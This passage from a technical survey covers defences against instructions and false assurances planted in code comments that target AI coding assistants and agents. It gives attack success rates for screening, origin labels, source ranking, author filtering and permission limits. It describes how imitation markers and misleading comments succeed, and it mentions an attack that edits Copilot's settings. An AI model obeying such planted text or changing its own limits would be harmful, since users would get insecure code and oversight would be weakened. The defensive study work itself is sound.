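| All three together | 78.4% | 74.5% |

Phi-3 missed 29–32% of the insecure completions, and the three screens together missed 22–26%. About 85% of completions were insecure before screening, so roughly a quarter of all completions (0.85 × 0.29) would have been insecure and passed Phi-3. On ordinary tasks with no screening, only 1.7–5.1% of the models' completions were insecure.

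Both references come from automatic tools, so a flaw that no program flagged doesn't count as a miss, and a false alarm by one program can count as a flaw that the others missed. The true rates could be higher or lower than those measured. The programs seem to flag little ordinary code. All five together flagged at most 5.1% of the ordinary completions, so any one of them would flag no more than that. Safe code that handles visitors' input might trigger more alarms, but the ordinary tasks contained little of it.

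Phi-3 is an old and very small model, and a current one would probably catch more. The prompt had told the models to delete the instruction comments, which gave the screens an advantage they might not have in practice. If such a comment stays in the code, a language model screening the output will read it too.

### Why completion and agent edits are harder to protect

A reviewer can do without the comments because it can still examine the code. If someone deletes the assurance in `read_upload`, the missing check is still visible. In completion, the comment may be the developer's own request and the only statement of what the missing code should do, in which case removing it to protect the model also removes the task.

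A completion tool therefore has to keep the developer's comments and distrust everyone else's, although its input doesn't reliably show which are which.

Removing comments from files creates a further problem for a coding agent, because its edits must fit the real file and a careless tool would delete every colleague's comments along with the planted one. Running the agent twice, with and without the comments, doesn't help much either. If it writes a download page each time, the two versions will differ for many reasons unrelated to an attack, and a tool can't combine them as it could combine two verdicts. The remaining defences are screening, which misses a good deal, and methods that depend on knowing where the text came from.

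### Marking text by origin

A tool can put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat it as data. The weakness is that the markers are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models may judge who is speaking from a text's form instead of its origin. Day and colleagues saw something similar when they placed instructions at the end of a README file, where those inside imitation system markers succeeded far more often than plain ones.

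Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the marking into the model. The application labels every token with one of four origins: the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user and other trusted text, or untrusted text. The attacker can't write these labels, because they travel separately from the words. A language model works out how much each token should draw on each earlier one by calculating a score, and Zhang and colleagues add a term for origin:

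score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The first part depends on the content of tokens i and j, and d is a fixed scaling number. The second depends only on their origins, rᵢ and rⱼ. B starts out strongly negative when the model's own tokens or the user's draw on untrusted ones, so untrusted text has little influence whatever it says. Further training then teaches the model to work with the labels. The results on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, were:

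| Defence | Attack success, test resembling the training data | Attack success, three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 17.2–24.1% |
| Markers around outside text | 11.7% | 4.1–22.4% |
| SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions | 2.0% | 0–6.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues' training without origin labels | 0.8% | 0.3–8.6% |
| The same training with origin labels | 0.7% | 0–0.03% |

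Attacks tailored to the labelled model, with full access to its weights, succeeded less than 2% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues set the origin term, B, to zero in the finished model, the attack success rate rose to between 68% and 90%, so that term provided most of the protection. The labelled Llama model's general answers were about as good as the original's, although a Mistral model's got somewhat worse.

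The tests covered tasks such as classifying texts and solving maths problems, and used no source files. In the training examples, and in the test that resembles them, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. This helped the defence a great deal, because an application would have to locate the attack before it could label text so precisely.

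A source file from a stranger would normally get a single label. If that label is "untrusted", the model can hardly read the code, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate text in the untrusted class is suppressed too. In code, unlike ordinary prose, a parser can separate comments from the rest of the file, so a tool could label only the comments in outside files as untrusted. But this would reduce their influence so sharply that it would be close to deleting them, with the same loss of honest documentation.

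### Training models to rank their sources

Companies can train an existing model to give instructions different authority depending on their source, without adopting a new architecture. Munir and colleagues consider this the leading defence against instructions planted in code, but they didn't test it. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for training leading models this way.

The closest results on code come from Anthropic's published tests of its models. According to VentureBeat, planted instructions never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*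 gives results for two stronger models released since. On a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attack success rates after 15 attempts were 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

These figures fit Nakibly and Babo's finding that most recent models ignored the hidden instructions on GitHub. They don't show how much of the resistance comes from training to rank sources, and the coding result may depend heavily on the environment's restrictions. The figures also cover only instructions, and ranking sources does little against a false claim like the one in `read_upload`.

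### Using the record of who wrote what

Version control already records much of the provenance that a model lacks. GitHub uses it in Agentic Workflows, a system for agents that do routine jobs in a project. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust. Work that maintainers have merged ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, then strangers with no history, and finally blocked users. The project chooses a minimum level, and the filter removes anything below it before the model receives it.

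Public projects exclude outside contributors' content by default. This prevents an agent meant to sort bug reports from seeing most of them, so GitHub's example of a maintenance agent uses a less strict setting.

GitHub publishes no success rates for the filter. It should stop the hidden instructions in bug reports that Nakibly and Babo found, since strangers wrote many of those reports. It has a serious gap against planted comments, because all the text in a contribution gets the highest level of trust once a maintainer merges it. A false comment that reviewers missed months ago therefore passes even the strictest setting.

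A finer method would label each line with the person who last changed it. A reviewer could then discount a comment's assurances about code when the same outsider wrote both. The labels would be imperfect, because reformatting a file can assign every line to whoever did it, and pasted code appears under the name of the developer who pasted it. Nobody seems to have tested whether models use such labels well.

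### Limits on what an agent may do

The remaining defences are designed to limit the damage when planted text works. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this approach in Agentic Workflows, where the agents hold no passwords or access keys, a firewall restricts which sites they can contact, and the system logs what they do. InfoQ (2026) explains that the agents can only propose changes, which the system checks before committing.

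*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that rules in a prompt fail as the only defence, and that the limits a tool enforces determine how far a missed instruction can spread. It also recommends judging a test by the agent's actions, so an agent that declines to reveal a secret but uses a forbidden tool has failed.

A limit of this kind adds a third factor to the success rate that Day and colleagues used:

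attack success rate = R × C × P,

where R is the chance that the agent opens the planted text, C is the chance that it then obeys, and P is the chance that the tool and the user let the action through. Their agent could run commands without asking, so P was 1 and the attack succeeded in 38% of sessions for the most exposed source files. If a user had to approve each command and refused nine in ten of the planted ones, the rate would fall to 3.8%, with no change to the model. Blocking the command altogether would bring it to zero.

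The 3.8% is only an illustration, and P depends on people paying attention. Microsoft's developers found that users were turning off all of VS Code's confirmations without much thought. A limit also fails if the agent can change it, as Rehberger's attack on Copilot's settings file showed. Limits enforced outside the agent's reach are more reliable, but agents need wide permissions for I/O-heavy work such as installing packages.

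Permissions cannot stop an agent from writing a flawed function when writing functions is its job. If an agent believes the false comment on `read_upload` and builds an unsafe download page, it stays within every limit described here, and P becomes the chance that someone accepts the edit. Holding changes for inspection helps only if the inspection catches the flaw. The screens discussed earlier missed a fifth or more of the flaws, and reviewers may read the same false comment.

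The studies count different things, so the results below are comparable only where the source is the same.

| Defence | Task | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing comments | Review | 93.2% of flaws caught (Thornton) | Loses honest explanations |
| Neutral names | Review | No trial by Cloudflare, which recommends it | Can make a program's purpose harder to see |
| Cleaning suspicious parts | Mixed code tasks | Attack success down from 18–27% to 6–8% (Cheng and colleagues) | 6-point loss on one coding benchmark; weak against informed attackers |
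| Prompt to distrust comments | Review | Induced misses down from 14 to 4 (Thornton) | No extra calls; false alarms unmeasured |
| Filtering out uncheckable claims | Review | Under 3% of tailored comments got through (Wu and Nita-Rotaru) | Also removes true claims of that kind |
| Warning about comments that pose as requirements | Agent | Attack success down from 34.6% to 1.3% (*EVOMAL*) | Covers one form of attack |
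| Two readings | Review | 96.1% of flaws caught (Thornton) | Double the model calls; probably more false alarms |
| Static analyser's findings | Review | 96.9% of flaws caught (Thornton) | Every flaw was one that analysers can find |
| Screening the output | Completion | Best single screen missed 29–32% (Munir and colleagues) | Flagged at most 5.1% of ordinary code |
| Origin labels in the model | Text tasks, no code | Attack success below 1% (Zhang and colleagues) | Suppresses legitimate outside text |
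| Training to rank sources | Restricted coding environment | No successes in 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | Little help against false claims |
| Filtering by author | Agent | No published success rate (GitHub Next) | Hides outsiders' reports; trusts merged comments |
| Approval and staged changes | Agent | No published success rate (GitHub) | Takes users' time; flawed code can still pass |
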